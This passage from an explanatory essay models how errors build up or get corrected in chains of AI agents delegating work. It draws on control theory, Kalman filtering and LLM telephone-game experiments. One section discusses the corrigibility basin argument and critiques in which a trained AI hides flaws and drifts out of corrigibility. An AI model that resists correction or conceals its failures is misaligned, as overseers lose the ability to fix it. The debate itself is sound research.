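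Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UAVGENT*, work out a full example with drones. A person gives an instruction such as to follow a group of cars in a grid. A language model turns it into target positions and checks at regular intervals whether the formation still matches the instruction, while a conventional controller steers the drones. Between checks the controller shrinks the formation error at a rate λ, and disturbances such as wind push back with a strength of at most w. At each check the model may move the target formation by at most J. With a time Δ between checks and α = e^(−λΔ), the error η just after each check satisfies

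η_{k+1} ≤ αη_k + (w/λ)(1−α) + J.

This is the contraction bound with c = α, and the error settles at no more than w/λ + J/(1−α).

So far this is only the distance from the positions the language model has set, which may not be what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model switch at random between a correct state, in which its targets are within ε_C of the user's intent, and a wrong state, in which they are within a larger distance ε_W. If π is the long-run share of checks in the wrong state, the average distance from the user's intent is at most

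w/λ + J/(λΔ) + ε_C + π(ε_W − ε_C).

For example, a hypothetical model that is within 1 meter when correct, within 10 meters when wrong, and wrong a tenth of the time adds 1.9 meters to the bound, however long the mission lasts. A wrong verdict displaces the target, but displacements do not accumulate because the next check compares the formation with the stored instruction again.

Even if the controller removed all tracking error at every check, the tightest tolerance Zhang and colleagues could guarantee would still be at least the verifier's error plus whatever the disturbances add before the next check.

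This is encouraging for delegation because a fallible checker can still support a bound. But the contraction comes from the controller, whose behavior follows from its equations. A chain made only of language models has no such controller, so its contraction would have to come from re-anchoring. The proof also assumes that the model's error is bounded even in the wrong state, and that the instruction and the network of neighboring drones stay fixed. The paper's simulations, with up to 24 drones, illustrate how the model regroups a formation after the cars split up, but they do not estimate π or ε_W. Finally, the bound covers a long mission run by three layers, but a delegation chain needs a bound that holds as layers are added.

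### When a layer can correct only so much

The linear model does not limit the size of a correction, but real layers may have less freedom. A worker might adjust a threshold by a few dollars on its own judgment and leave larger changes to the manager.

Suppose each layer removes a fifth of its error but never more than C = $4, and each handoff adds a bias of $5. Without the ceiling, the error would settle at $25. With it, the error passes $20 at the eighth layer. From then on, each layer removes $4 while each handoff adds $5, so the error grows by $1 per layer and, leaving random slips aside, reaches about $113 at the hundredth layer. No value of κ prevents this growth if the bias exceeds C, because κ has no effect once the ceiling applies.

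A ceiling slightly above the bias restores the bound but not much of the accuracy. With C = $6, the ceiling applies to errors above $30, where the net pull toward the source is only $1 per layer, much smaller than the random slips, which have a standard deviation of $10. Above $30, the long-run probability of exceeding a given error falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional $50, so errors of $100 or more are common even though the average bias would lead one to expect $25. Without bias, any positive ceiling is enough to keep the error bounded.

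A ceiling combined with amplification is worse, because error can grow without limit even in a chain without bias. If a = 1.25 and a layer can remove at most C = $20, an error of $70 grows to $87.50 and falls to $67.50 after correction, but an error of $90 grows to $112.50 and falls only to $92.50. Growth and correction cancel exactly at C/(a−1), which is $80 here. Below that threshold the chain can return to the source, and above it each layer increases the error.

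### When correction works only near the objective

The $80 in this example is the radius of a basin of attraction, the region in which errors shrink. A basin can also arise because a layer needs a clue that something is wrong before it checks the original request. A worker told to "get the payment batch ready for approval and release" may wonder who approves and look up the request, but one told that approval is complete and the payments are due today has no such reason to check.

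Suppose correction works as in the linear model within a radius R of the source and stops beyond it. While the error stays small, this chain looks the same as a safe one. But normally distributed slips have no maximum size, so a run of them eventually carries the chain past R.

How long this takes depends on R and on the stationary variance V, which is σ²/(κ(2−κ)) in the unamplified chain. Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, proves that for noise that is small relative to R, the mean time to escape grows roughly as

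exp(R²/2V).

For κ = 0.2 and σ = 1, V is 2.78. At R = 5 the formula gives e^4.5, or 90 layers. Doubling the radius to R = 10 quadruples the exponent and gives e^18, or about 66 million layers. The formula leaves out a constant multiplier, and a direct calculation for this chain gives mean escape times of roughly 600 layers at R = 5 and 500 million at R = 10. A chain of 20 layers would very probably stay inside either basin, so a test on chains of that length could not distinguish the two basins from each other or from a chain whose correction works everywhere.

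| Chain, σ = 1 and no bias | V | exp(R²/2V) at R = 5 | exp(R²/2V) at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.2, no amplification | 2.78 | 90 | 66 million |
| κ = 0.3, a = 1.25 | 4.27 | 19 | 120,000 |

Jung also shows that the chance of escape within N layers is at most 2N·exp(−R²/2V). At R = 10 and κ = 0.2, this limit is about 3 in 100,000 over a thousand layers. Strictly speaking, the error in such a chain is unbounded as depth grows without limit, but this would not matter for any chain someone is likely to build.

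The long escape times depend heavily on the absence of bias. With σ = $10 and a bias of $5, the chain at κ = 0.2 settles around $25 from the source. If R is $50, that leaves only $25 before the limit on that side, or 1.5 of the chain's long-run standard deviations, and the chain typically escapes within a few dozen layers. If R is $100, the exponent falls from 18 to about 10, and the formula's estimate falls from 66 million layers to 25,000.

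The formula depends just as much on slips being normally distributed. In Jung's proof, the most likely way to escape the basin is through a run of slips in the same direction that get steadily larger. For R = 10, the last three are about 2.3, 2.9 and 3.6 standard deviations. Such runs are extremely rare if slips are independent, and more common if they are correlated. A single gross misreading can also cause an escape without a run. If one handoff in a thousand produces an error larger than the basin, the mean escape time is at most about a thousand layers, whatever the formula gives.

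The pattern of long apparent stability followed by departure is familiar from other fields. *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes* (Högnäs and Jung, 2019) studies it in processes whose pull toward the center is nonlinear, and gives the example of an animal population that stays near its carrying capacity for a long time before dying out.

### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

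The best-known claim of this kind in AI safety is an informal argument from 2017 by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. An AI is corrigible if it helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes, including mistakes in its own goals, and does not resist being shut down or changed.

Christiano argues that an AI system that builds or shapes its successors will generally prefer ones that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion persists or gets worse, as in a chain with κ = 0. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It needs only a rough idea of those preferences, because even a rough idea includes the overseer's wish for the agent to understand them better. Agents that start anywhere near the overseer's preferences should therefore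 move toward them, so developers do not have to get them exactly right at first.

In the terms above, this is a claim that f leaves the overseer's preferences fixed and contracts within some radius R. Christiano also limited the radius, writing that a corrigible system would keep managing its drift unless the drift became large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself, and that some small changes to a mind might lead out of the basin. His argument includes no values for c, D or R and no definition of the distance.

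In a delegation chain, the equivalent would be a worker that has lost the instruction not to issue payments but still suspects that a user would want to be asked before money leaves the account. It can recover the instruction by asking. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* contrasts this with ambitious value learning, in which an AI tries to learn human values and act on them directly, and asks whether those values might have their own basin.

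Critics have attacked each part of the claim. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and increasingly so as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. If so, the correction depends on knowledge it was supposed to work without. Other critics doubt that corrigibility is an attractor until someone, perhaps the AI itself, finds a way to keep a system's goals stable while it learns and reflects on them.

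Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, now accepts the objection that an AI whose behavior is close to corrigible may still need large changes, such as a different architecture, to become fully corrigible. The mathematics supports this objection, because a map can contract under one measure of distance and expand under another. An argument that errors shrink must therefore use the measure of distance that applies to the actual correction process.

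Gillen (2025) makes the most developed objection, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that a ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and poor handling, which the builders fix, but to predict what a storm does to rusted bolts they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen expects AI developers, similarly, to fix the failures they can see and then run out of evidence, leaving flaws that appear only after an AI has done a great deal of research, learning and self-improvement. Training against a visible failure may also hide it without removing its cause.

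In other words, κ is high for visible errors and close to zero for the rest. Such a chain could look strongly contracting in every test and still drift, as with the earlier vendor list that no layer checks.

In the discussion of Gillen's post, a critic replied that the AI could report problems as they begin to appear, before they have changed its behavior much. Gillen granted that this can happen but expected many of the changes to be abrupt, since an agent that stops endorsing a habit usually does so at once. The critic answered that people often take a long time to change a habit they no longer endorse, and that those who lose their religious faith tend to lose it in stages. They disagree about whether an AI near the edge of the basin would move in many small steps, with time for a correction after each, or cross the edge in a single step.

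Another reply is that every problem caught improves the odds. Gillen agrees, but expects the benefit to level off quickly as visible problems run out. A separate objection is that a mind can change in millions of ways, and it seems unlikely that all of them lead back to corrigibility. Defenders answer that training and self-modification probably change a system in relatively few of those ways, so the basin needs to be stable only against those changes.

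Experiments could narrow these disagreements by shifting an agent's objective by known amounts and recording how far the next agent moves back toward the original. Essentially no empirical work has followed Harms's proposal, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers, as Harms notes in an interview with Robert Wiblin.

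## What happens when correction is noisy, occasional or late?

In the models so far, every layer reads the user's request correctly, checks against it every time, and corrects its current error. A real agent may misread the request, skip the check, or receive a correction based on the error from several steps earlier. Misreading makes the error larger but leaves it bounded, while skipped checks and late corrections can remove the bound.

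### Misreading the source

A layer that goes back to the user's request still has to interpret it. An instruction to flag invoices that differ from their purchase orders by more than $100 doesn't settle whether the difference includes tax. Let r_k be the error in layer k's reading of the source. It is random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and independent from layer to layer. The layer then moves a fraction κ of the way toward its reading, not toward the source itself. Leaving bias aside for now,

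e_{k+1} = (1−κ)e_k + κr_k + ε_k.

Each layer now adds two independent random terms, with variances κ²τ² and σ², so the stationary variance becomes

(σ² + κ²τ²)/(κ(2−κ)).

This is still finite for every κ between 0 and 2, but full correction is no longer the best choice. The table gives the long-run spread for σ = 1.

| κ | Exact reading | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
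| 0.39 | 1.26 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 |

At κ = 1 with τ = 2, each layer ignores its brief and relies on its own reading of the original objective, which gives a variance of 5. Moving only a ninth of the way toward that reading gives the same variance in the long run. In a chain of fewer than five handoffs, full correction is worse than none, because without correction the variance doesn't reach 5 until the fifth handoff.

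The best κ weighs two estimates of what the user wants. The brief has an error with variance P, and the layer's own reading has an error with variance τ². If the layer gives its reading a weight of κ and the brief a weight of 1−κ, the combined variance is (1−κ)²P + κ²τ². This is smallest at

κ = P/(P+τ²),

where it equals Pτ²/(P+τ²). The next handoff adds σ², and in a settled chain this must bring the variance back to P. Therefore P² − σ²P − σ²τ² = 0, and

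P = (σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²τ²))/2.

For σ = 1 and τ = 2, P is 2.56 and the best κ is 0.39.

Engineers call this weight the steady-state Kalman gain. The Kalman filter, published by Rudolf Kalman in 1960, tracks a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) gives the filter's general equations, which reduce to the ones above when the filter directly measures a single quantity. The filter's estimate follows a moving target, whereas a delegation chain's objective drifts from a fixed one, but the gap from the target obeys the same equation in both cases.

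The best κ depends on τ and σ only through their ratio. It is 0.83 if reading errors are half the size of handoff errors, 0.62 if they are equal, and 0.18 if reading errors are five times as large. It is also lower near the top of the chain, because early briefs have accumulated less error. When τ = 2σ, it is 0.20 for the manager, 0.31 for the team lead and 0.36 for the worker.

The Kalman gain is derived for handoffs with no bias. A bias of b per handoff leaves an offset of b/κ, as before, which stronger correction reduces. With b = 0.3, σ = 1 and τ = 2, the κ that minimizes the root-mean-square error rises from 0.39 to just under 0.5.

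### When every layer makes the same misreading

The filter also relies on independent readings, so that one layer's mistake partly cancels another's. Copies of one model may instead resolve an ambiguity in the same way. Suppose that every layer takes the $100 to exclude tax, which amounts to a threshold of $120 on the full invoice. With m for this shared $20 misreading, the average error obeys

average of e_{k+1} = (1−κ) × average of e_k + κm,

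which settles at m whatever the value of κ. Stronger correction shrinks the offset from a handoff bias, but here it only moves the chain to $120 sooner.

A partly shared misreading combines the two cases. If half of the reading variance is shared by all layers and half is fresh at each layer, then at τ = 2 the shared half adds 2 to the long-run variance at any κ. The fresh half acts as ordinary reading error with a variance of 2, for which the best κ is 0.5. The total variance is then 4, compared with 2.56 when the readings are independent. The best κ is higher than with independent readings, even though the readings are no more accurate, because κ doesn't affect the variance from the shared half.

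### Correcting only sometimes

In the recall-vote experiment by Hsu and colleagues, most receivers either kept the inherited verdict or returned fully to their own. A model in which each layer either corrects fully or does nothing may describe this better than one with steady partial correction.

Let each layer return fully to the source with probability p. Otherwise it multiplies its inherited error by the amplification factor a. The next handoff adds a slip in either case, so the stationary variance V satisfies V = (1−p)a²V + σ², which gives

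V = σ²/(1 − (1−p)a²).

Without amplification, the variance is σ²/p, which is finite for any p above 0. If σ² = 1 and each layer has a one-in-five chance of fully correcting the error, the variance is 5, compared with 2.78 when every layer removes a fifth of the error. Both chains remove the same share of error on average, but when correction is irregular, some errors pass through many layers untouched.

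With amplification, the variance is finite only if

p > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.25, p must exceed 0.36 to keep the error variance bounded. Ten layers in a row skip the check with probability (1−p)^10, and over those layers the variance of an old error grows by a factor of a^20, or about 87. At p = 0.36, the probability is about 1 in 87, and the two factors cancel exactly. At a lower p, the probability of a gap falls more slowly with its length than the variance grows.

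Sinopoli and colleagues found this threshold while studying networks of wireless sensors that sometimes lose their measurements. The tracked quantity grows by a factor a at each step, and a measurement arrives with a fixed probability. For a single quantity, the expected squared error stays bounded only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/a². Their worked example also has a growth factor of 1.25 in absolute value and a threshold of 0.36. Their measurements are noisy, but the noise does not change the threshold, which depends on how fast the error grows between corrections. Noise limits how close a correction gets to the target.

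Weak corrections do change it. If a layer that checks removes only a fraction κ of its error, Sinopoli and colleagues' result for filters with a constant gain implies that p must exceed

(1 − 1/a²)/(1 − (1−κ)²).

At a = 1.25, layers that remove half of the error when they check must check at least 48% of the time. Layers that remove a fifth would have to check more than 100% of the time, which agrees with the earlier result that κ = 0.2 is only just too weak at this amplification.

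A filter does better when it adjusts its gain to the time since the last measurement. With σ = 1, τ = 2 and no amplification, the best κ is 0.39 if every layer checks the request, but about 0.74 for a layer whose brief has passed through ten handoffs since the last check. A layer can adjust κ this way only if the brief records when someone last checked the request.

Skipped checks may also come in clusters, since a brief that has lost every hint of a restriction gives the next layer little reason to look for one. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in a later paper also titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analyze losses in which each outcome depends on the one before. In the full-reset model, whether the variance stays finite depends on the chance that a layer skips its check when the layer above has skipped. At a = 1.25 this chance must be below 64%. If 80% of skips lead to another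 skip, the variance is infinite even when half of all layers check, well above the 36% threshold.

### Chains that settle but still have infinite variance

Below the threshold, a chain does not necessarily drift steadily away from the objective. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in another paper titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved under standard conditions that the filter's error variance settles into a fixed distribution for any arrival probability above zero. Below the critical probability, the mean of that distribution can be infinite. They also warn that a finite mean gives little information about fluctuations, which can make an estimate unusable for long periods.

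Whether the average error stays finite depends on how one measures error. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, showed that the average size of the error stays finite if p exceeds 1 − 1/a, which is 0.20 for a = 1.25. Between 0.20 and 0.36, the average size is bounded but the average square is not. Censi argues that neither threshold is the uniquely correct point at which behavior changes. For delegation, the choice depends on how much harm large errors do. The root-mean-square criterion gives them extra weight, so under it the relevant threshold is 0.36.

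Such chains belong to a larger class that the mathematician Harry Kesten studied. Kesten (1973), in *Random Difference Equations and Renewal Theory for Products of Random Matrices*, considered recursions of the form

e_{k+1} = M_k e_k + Q_k,

where the pairs (M_k, Q_k) are random and independent from step to step. In a delegation chain, M_k is the factor by which a layer multiplies its inherited error after any correction, and Q_k is the new error. If the average of log|M| is negative, the error settles into a stationary distribution. If M is sometimes above 1 in size, there is usually also an exponent α for which the average of |M|^α is exactly 1. Under some technical conditions, the chance of an error larger than t then falls in proportion to

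t^(−α).

This is a power law, which declines much more slowly than a normal distribution. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean size is infinite if α is 1 or less. The power law appears even if the multipliers and the new errors have light tails, as normal distributions do (*Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, 2025). Large errors come from runs of layers with multipliers above 1, so no single slip has to be extreme. *A simple proof of heavy tail estimates for affine type Lipschitz recursions* (Buraczewski and Damek, 2016) covers recursions that only resemble this one, which is useful because real layers are unlikely to multiply errors exactly.

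Suppose the typical layer removes a fifth of its error, so the median multiplier is 0.8. If log M is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the multipliers lie between 0.49 and 1.32, and a third of layers make the error worse. The variance is infinite because α is about 1.8, even though the average multiplier is only 0.91. If the standard deviation of log M were 0.4, α would be 2.8 and the spread would settle at 2.9 for σ = 1. A small change in how much layers vary therefore determines whether the root-mean-square error is bounded, even though the typical layer corrects equally well.

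### A worked case at p = 0.2

If each layer fully resets the error with probability p and otherwise multiplies it by a, the tail exponent α solves (1−p)a^α = 1. With p = 0.2 and a = 1.25, α = 1 because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the error's average size and variance are both infinite.

Kesten's theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it requires the nonzero multipliers to vary in a certain way, and here they all have the same value. *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case* (2016) shows that the tail can then be irregular. Manrubia and Zanette (1999), in *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events*, solved a process with resets directly and found a power law for every reset probability. Their formula also gives a tail exponent of 1 here, which they call the explosion threshold because the mean is about to become infinite. Their process has no slips between resets, but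 if the slips are normally distributed, the irregularities in the tail are far too small to notice. In their simulations, varying the value to which the process resets did not change the exponent, so a layer that misreads the source when it resets should not change it either.

With σ = $10 and no bias, the chance that the error in a long chain exceeds t is close to $12/t when t is large. About 12% of errors exceed $100, 1.2% exceed $1,000 and 0.12% exceed $10,000. The table compares this chain with one in which every layer amplifies the error by 1.25 and then removes a fifth of the result, so the error follows a random walk.

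| Layers | Occasional: median size | Occasional: root-mean-square | Steady: median size | Steady: root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12 | $20 | $12 | $17 |
| 10 | $17 | $58 | $21 | $32 |
| 30 | $18 | $568 | $37 | $55 |
| 100 | $18 | $1.4 million | $67 | $100 |

Occasional correction gives a lower median error, which has practically settled by the tenth layer, but a much higher root-mean-square error. A researcher who measured ten such chains of 30 layers would have an even chance of seeing no error above about $180, and could easily conclude that the error had stopped growing.

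In practice, errors are limited. Once a threshold exceeds the largest vendor invoice, the worker flags nothing, so a larger error has no further effect. But a high limit helps little. If every error above $10,000 counted as $10,000, the root-mean-square error in a long chain would still settle at about $490, roughly 27 times the median.

Regular checks avoid the problem without being more frequent on average. If every fifth layer returns to the source, no error passes through more than four layers without a check. The spread then rises from $10 just after a check to $38 just before the next one, and repeats this cycle however long the chain is. With random checks at the same rate, the root-mean-square error passes $38 within eight layers. A designer who can include only a few checks should schedule them instead of leaving each layer to decide whether to check.

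### Corrections that arrive late

A late correction can push a chain past the source. Suppose a threshold is $40 too high and a reviewer's corrections take two steps to arrive. Each correction subtracts 80% of the error the reviewer saw. The first lowers the error from $40 to $8. The next two also respond to the original $40, so each subtracts another $32 and the error becomes −$56. It falls to about −$62 before corrections for the negative error arrive, and these later push it up to +$86. The swings keep growing because the reviewer corrects the same error several times.

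Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyzes this effect for groups of language-model agents that discuss a claim over several rounds. In the model, some agents have verified evidence and always hold the correct belief. Each of the others moves toward its neighbors' beliefs and also receives a correction based on its own error d rounds earlier. The errors of the whole group can be split into independent patterns, and without outside influences each pattern follows

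e_{t+1} = a·e_t − β·e_{t−d}.

Here β is the strength of the delayed correction and a is the fraction of the error that one round of discussion leaves. Itkin's main results concern values of a between 0 and 1, so discussion alone doesn't amplify errors. As a approaches 1 and discussion contributes almost nothing, the correction is stable only if β stays below

2 sin(π/(4d+2)).

Without delay, the limit is 2, as in the basic model. It falls to 1, 0.62 and 0.45 for delays of one, two and three rounds. At the limit, a delay of d rounds makes the error oscillate with a period of 4d+2 rounds, so a delay of two gives a period of ten. Discussion that pulls agents toward correct neighbors raises the limit slightly. For a delay of two, it rises from 0.62 to 0.68 when a = 0.8.

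Amplification also narrows the range by raising the minimum β. If a is above 1, β must exceed a−1, or the error grows faster than the correction reduces it. At a = 1.25 this minimum is 0.25, which is equivalent to a minimum κ of 0.2 when the correction is applied after amplification. The table gives the stable range of β for the same recursion.

| Delay d | a close to 1 | a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
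| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.35 | none |

With a delay of four steps and amplification of 1.25, no correction strength keeps the error bounded, because any correction strong enough to overcome the growth also overshoots.

Delay increases the long-run spread even within the stable range. At a = 1, σ = 1 and β = 0.8, a delay of one step raises it from 1.02 to 2.00. At β = 0.2 it rises only from 1.67 to 1.85, so delay increases the spread more when correction is strong. Itkin shows that a steady bias leaves a constant offset that doesn't depend on the delay, provided the group is stable. With a bias b per step, the offset is b/(1−a+β).

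### Itkin's experiments

Itkin first tested the threshold on a simulated network with a more realistic verifier, whose corrections level off for large errors. Oscillation began at 1.017 times the predicted strength for delays of one, two and three steps. The tested strengths were about 3% apart, so the result matches the prediction within the test's resolution. But the simulation contained no language models, and agreement was likely because its verifier behaves like the linear one for small errors.

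The next experiment used real models but imposed the correction rule on them. Three agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A program computed each correction from the right answers and gave it to the agents, with instructions to follow it along with their peers' estimates and to use no outside knowledge. The correction strength was 0.5, which is stable without delay but well above the limit of 0.285 for a delay of five rounds. With Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the group's error varied almost five times as much with the delay as without it. The increase was significant for five of six models after adjustment for multiple tests. In those five, at least 96% of delayed runs overshot the right answer in both directions, compared with at most 4% of undelayed runs. The sixth, Mistral-Nemo, did so in 58% of delayed runs and no undelayed runs.

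These results show that language models can pass on a delayed correction closely enough to reproduce the predicted swings, but not that a verifier using its own judgment would produce the rule. Each run had only 22 states, too few to establish whether the swings would grow, persist or fade.

A larger study came closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions while four fixed peers gave wrong answers, and a verifier commented on the agents' answers either immediately or five rounds later. Agents often declined to answer, so many responses could not be scored as right or wrong. Delay could have increased or decreased the variability of the errors, depending on how the missing scores are filled in. When a separate analysis counted refusals as their own category, the variability of wrong answers rose with delay by 0.003 on one set of questions and 0.002 on the other,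 and both confidence intervals included zero. Natural verification may not follow the model's rule, or its corrections may be too weak to overshoot. The study cannot distinguish these explanations from a real effect obscured by the missing scores.

### Rounds of discussion and layers of delegation

In Itkin's model, each step is a round in which the same agents revise the same answers. A delegation chain moves through different agents, and each usually writes its brief once. If reviewing the team lead's brief takes two steps, the team lead has already delegated when the result arrives, and someone has to pass the correction down to whichever layer is then working. The model fits delegation better where a manager keeps the same subagents and repeatedly revises their instructions.

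A late correction can overshoot if it gives an amount of change instead of a target value. For example, "Lower the threshold by $32" can move the threshold too far if it has changed since the review. "The threshold is $100" avoids this problem because the receiving layer changes its current threshold only by the remaining difference. Re-anchoring also compares the current version with a target, so a layer that reads the source directly avoids the problem of delay. The stability limit applies to feedback that reports how far off an earlier version was.

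Oscillation also takes time to develop. With a delay of two steps, a full oscillation takes about ten steps, and most delegation chains have fewer layers than that. In a short chain, a delayed correction is more likely to arrive after the work is over than to cause oscillation. If a review takes three steps, a chain of three layers has finished before the first result comes back, and the worker may already have issued the payments.

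## Toward what does a chain return?

A chain's error can stay bounded even if its layers never go back to the user's request. An agent with an unclear brief fills the gaps with what such tasks usually involve. If every layer does this, the chain moves toward the usual task and settles there, however unusual the original request was.

### Returning to the usual task

Suppose the agents in the payment example expect a company to flag invoices that are off by more than $200, while this user asked for $100. Write x_k for the threshold at layer k and μ for the expected $200. Each layer gives a weight of w to the threshold in its brief and 1−w to its own expectation, and adds a random slip:

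x_{k+1} = w·x_k + (1−w)μ + ε_k.

Subtracting μ from both sides gives

x_{k+1} − μ = w(x_k − μ) + ε_k.

This is the first-order autoregressive model again, with 1−w in place of κ and distances measured from μ instead of from the source. After k layers, a share w^k of the original signal is left. At w = 0.8, the average threshold is $120 at the first layer, $149 at the third and $189 at the tenth, where 11% of the signal is left. If two users ask for thresholds $100 apart, their thresholds will be only $11 apart on average by the tenth layer.

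With slips of $10, the spread settles at about $17, the same as in a chain that corrects toward the source with κ = 0.2. The average error settles at $100, so the root-mean-square error never exceeds about $101 and counts as bounded. In a chain of agents that copy their briefs with the same slips, the error has no bound, but the root-mean-square error is lower for the first 102 layers.

*A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) derived this recursion for people who reproduce something from memory and pass the result on. In a 1932 experiment of this kind by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, an Egyptian hieroglyph resembling an owl gradually turned into a cat.

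Applied to the threshold, the derivation starts from an agent's prior, the probabilities it would assign to different thresholds before reading the brief. Let the prior be normal with mean μ and variance σ_0², and let the brief's wording blur the intended figure with variance σ_x². By Bayes' rule, the agent's best estimate is then wx + (1−w)μ, where x is the figure in the brief and

w = σ_0²/(σ_0² + σ_x²).

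A weight of 0.8 therefore means the prior's standard deviation is twice the wording's. If each agent draws its threshold at random from the probabilities it holds after reading, the thresholds in a long chain follow the prior exactly.

Relying on the prior makes a single agent's estimate more accurate on average. Repeating this down a chain loses the signal, because each layer treats its brief as if nobody had adjusted it yet. Clearer wording slows the loss, but the chain still ends at $200. If the blur is a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, w is 0.99, so 91% of the signal survives ten layers and 37% survives a hundred.

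### Convergence to the prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied iterated learning, in which each learner infers a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. They proved that if all learners share a prior and choose a language with the probability they assign to it after hearing the data, the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability. This holds for any set of languages and any amount of data per learner.

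The proof starts from the case where the languages at one step already follow the prior. Their utterances are then distributed exactly as the next learner expects. Updating on such data leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, so the next learner's language follows the prior too. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution, and the chain reaches it from any start if the chain is ergodic, which means roughly that it cannot get stuck or cycle.

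Suppose agents assume that 30% of payment tasks need approval. The theorem then implies that in a long chain, 30% of briefs will contain the ban on issuing payments, whether or not the user imposed it. The earlier formula for the share of chains without the ban, ε/(κ+ε), still holds, and Griffiths and Kalish derive the same expression for a choice between two languages. But κ now measures how often agents add a ban because payments often need one. An experimenter who counted these additions as recoveries would overestimate how well the chain follows its user.

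If no agent ever adds a ban that its brief lacks, a lost ban stays lost, so the chain is not ergodic and the survival curve applies instead. If learners always pick the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount of information passed on as well as on the prior. In the Gaussian case, Xu and Griffiths show that such a chain still centers on the prior mean, with a smaller spread.

The theorem's assumption of a shared prior fits a chain of copies of one model, but different models may pull toward different points. If layers that expect a threshold of $200 alternate with layers that expect $80, and all use w = 0.8, the average threshold eventually alternates between $147 and $133, neither of which any agent would have chosen or the user asked for.

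In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the theorem to infer GPT-4's prior assumptions. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads. A program then simulated ten new flips from that estimate for the next round. The chains started from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, but the estimates drifted toward 0% and 100%. Each task had 100 chains of 12 rounds, and the estimated time to convergence ranged from one round to eleven.

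In a separate set of judgments about causes, the priors recovered this way usually predicted GPT-4's answers a little better than a flat prior did. For generative causes, the correlation was 0.86 with the recovered priors and 0.85 with the flat prior. These results fit the theorem, but a program wrote the data for every round, so GPT-4 never had to restate anything for another agent.

### Attractors in chains of language models

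Experiments in which models do pass on their own text show a similar pull. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had chains of 50 agents rephrase, take inspiration from or continue a text. Each agent saw only its predecessor's version. The researchers tested six models, now old, on 20 starting texts with five chains per text, and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

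They found where a property was heading by fitting a line that predicts its final value from its initial value. If the line has intercept I and slope s, applying it repeatedly leads to I/(1−s), which they call the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1−s, where 0 means no pull and 1 means the starting text has no influence on the result.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, whatever the original text. The attractors' positions differed between models, so GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them.

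The strength describes a whole chain of 50 agents, so it is not comparable to κ. In the autoregressive model, a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a pull of only 1.4% per handoff, which would be barely noticeable in a three-layer chain. The difference between tasks matters more for delegation. Rephrasing is the task closest to passing on a brief faithfully, while a manager who plans the work and writes new instructions has more of the freedom that strengthened the attractors.

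General properties such as length are weak evidence of whether the content survived. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead measured factual accuracy as small models translated English documents into other languages and back for up to 100 rounds. In one chain through Thai, a report that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs wrecked a passing car became a report that a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

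A separate model scored each version by the share of its facts that the original supported. In the three most complex setups, which mixed models and languages, the score had fallen to between 0.054 and 0.075 by the tenth round and to 0.04 in all three by the hundredth. The score levelled off only because hardly any of the original facts were left to lose. So if delegation error levels off with depth, an experimenter needs to know how much of the request remains.

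Some chains stabilized much earlier. With French as the other language and almost no randomness in the model's word choice, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At the highest randomness setting, accuracy kept falling. More restrictive instructions also preserved more facts. A near-deterministic translator may soon reach a version that comes back unchanged after each round, which would stop the drift close to the original even though no step uses the original.

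In conversations between models, the pull also depends on the partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between two copies of the same model and then between different models. They represented each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When models debated copies of themselves, each model's final responses formed a separate region. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, on a measure that compares the distance to the nearest other region with the spread inside a region.

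When two different models debated, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than in their separate debates. The influence was often uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%.

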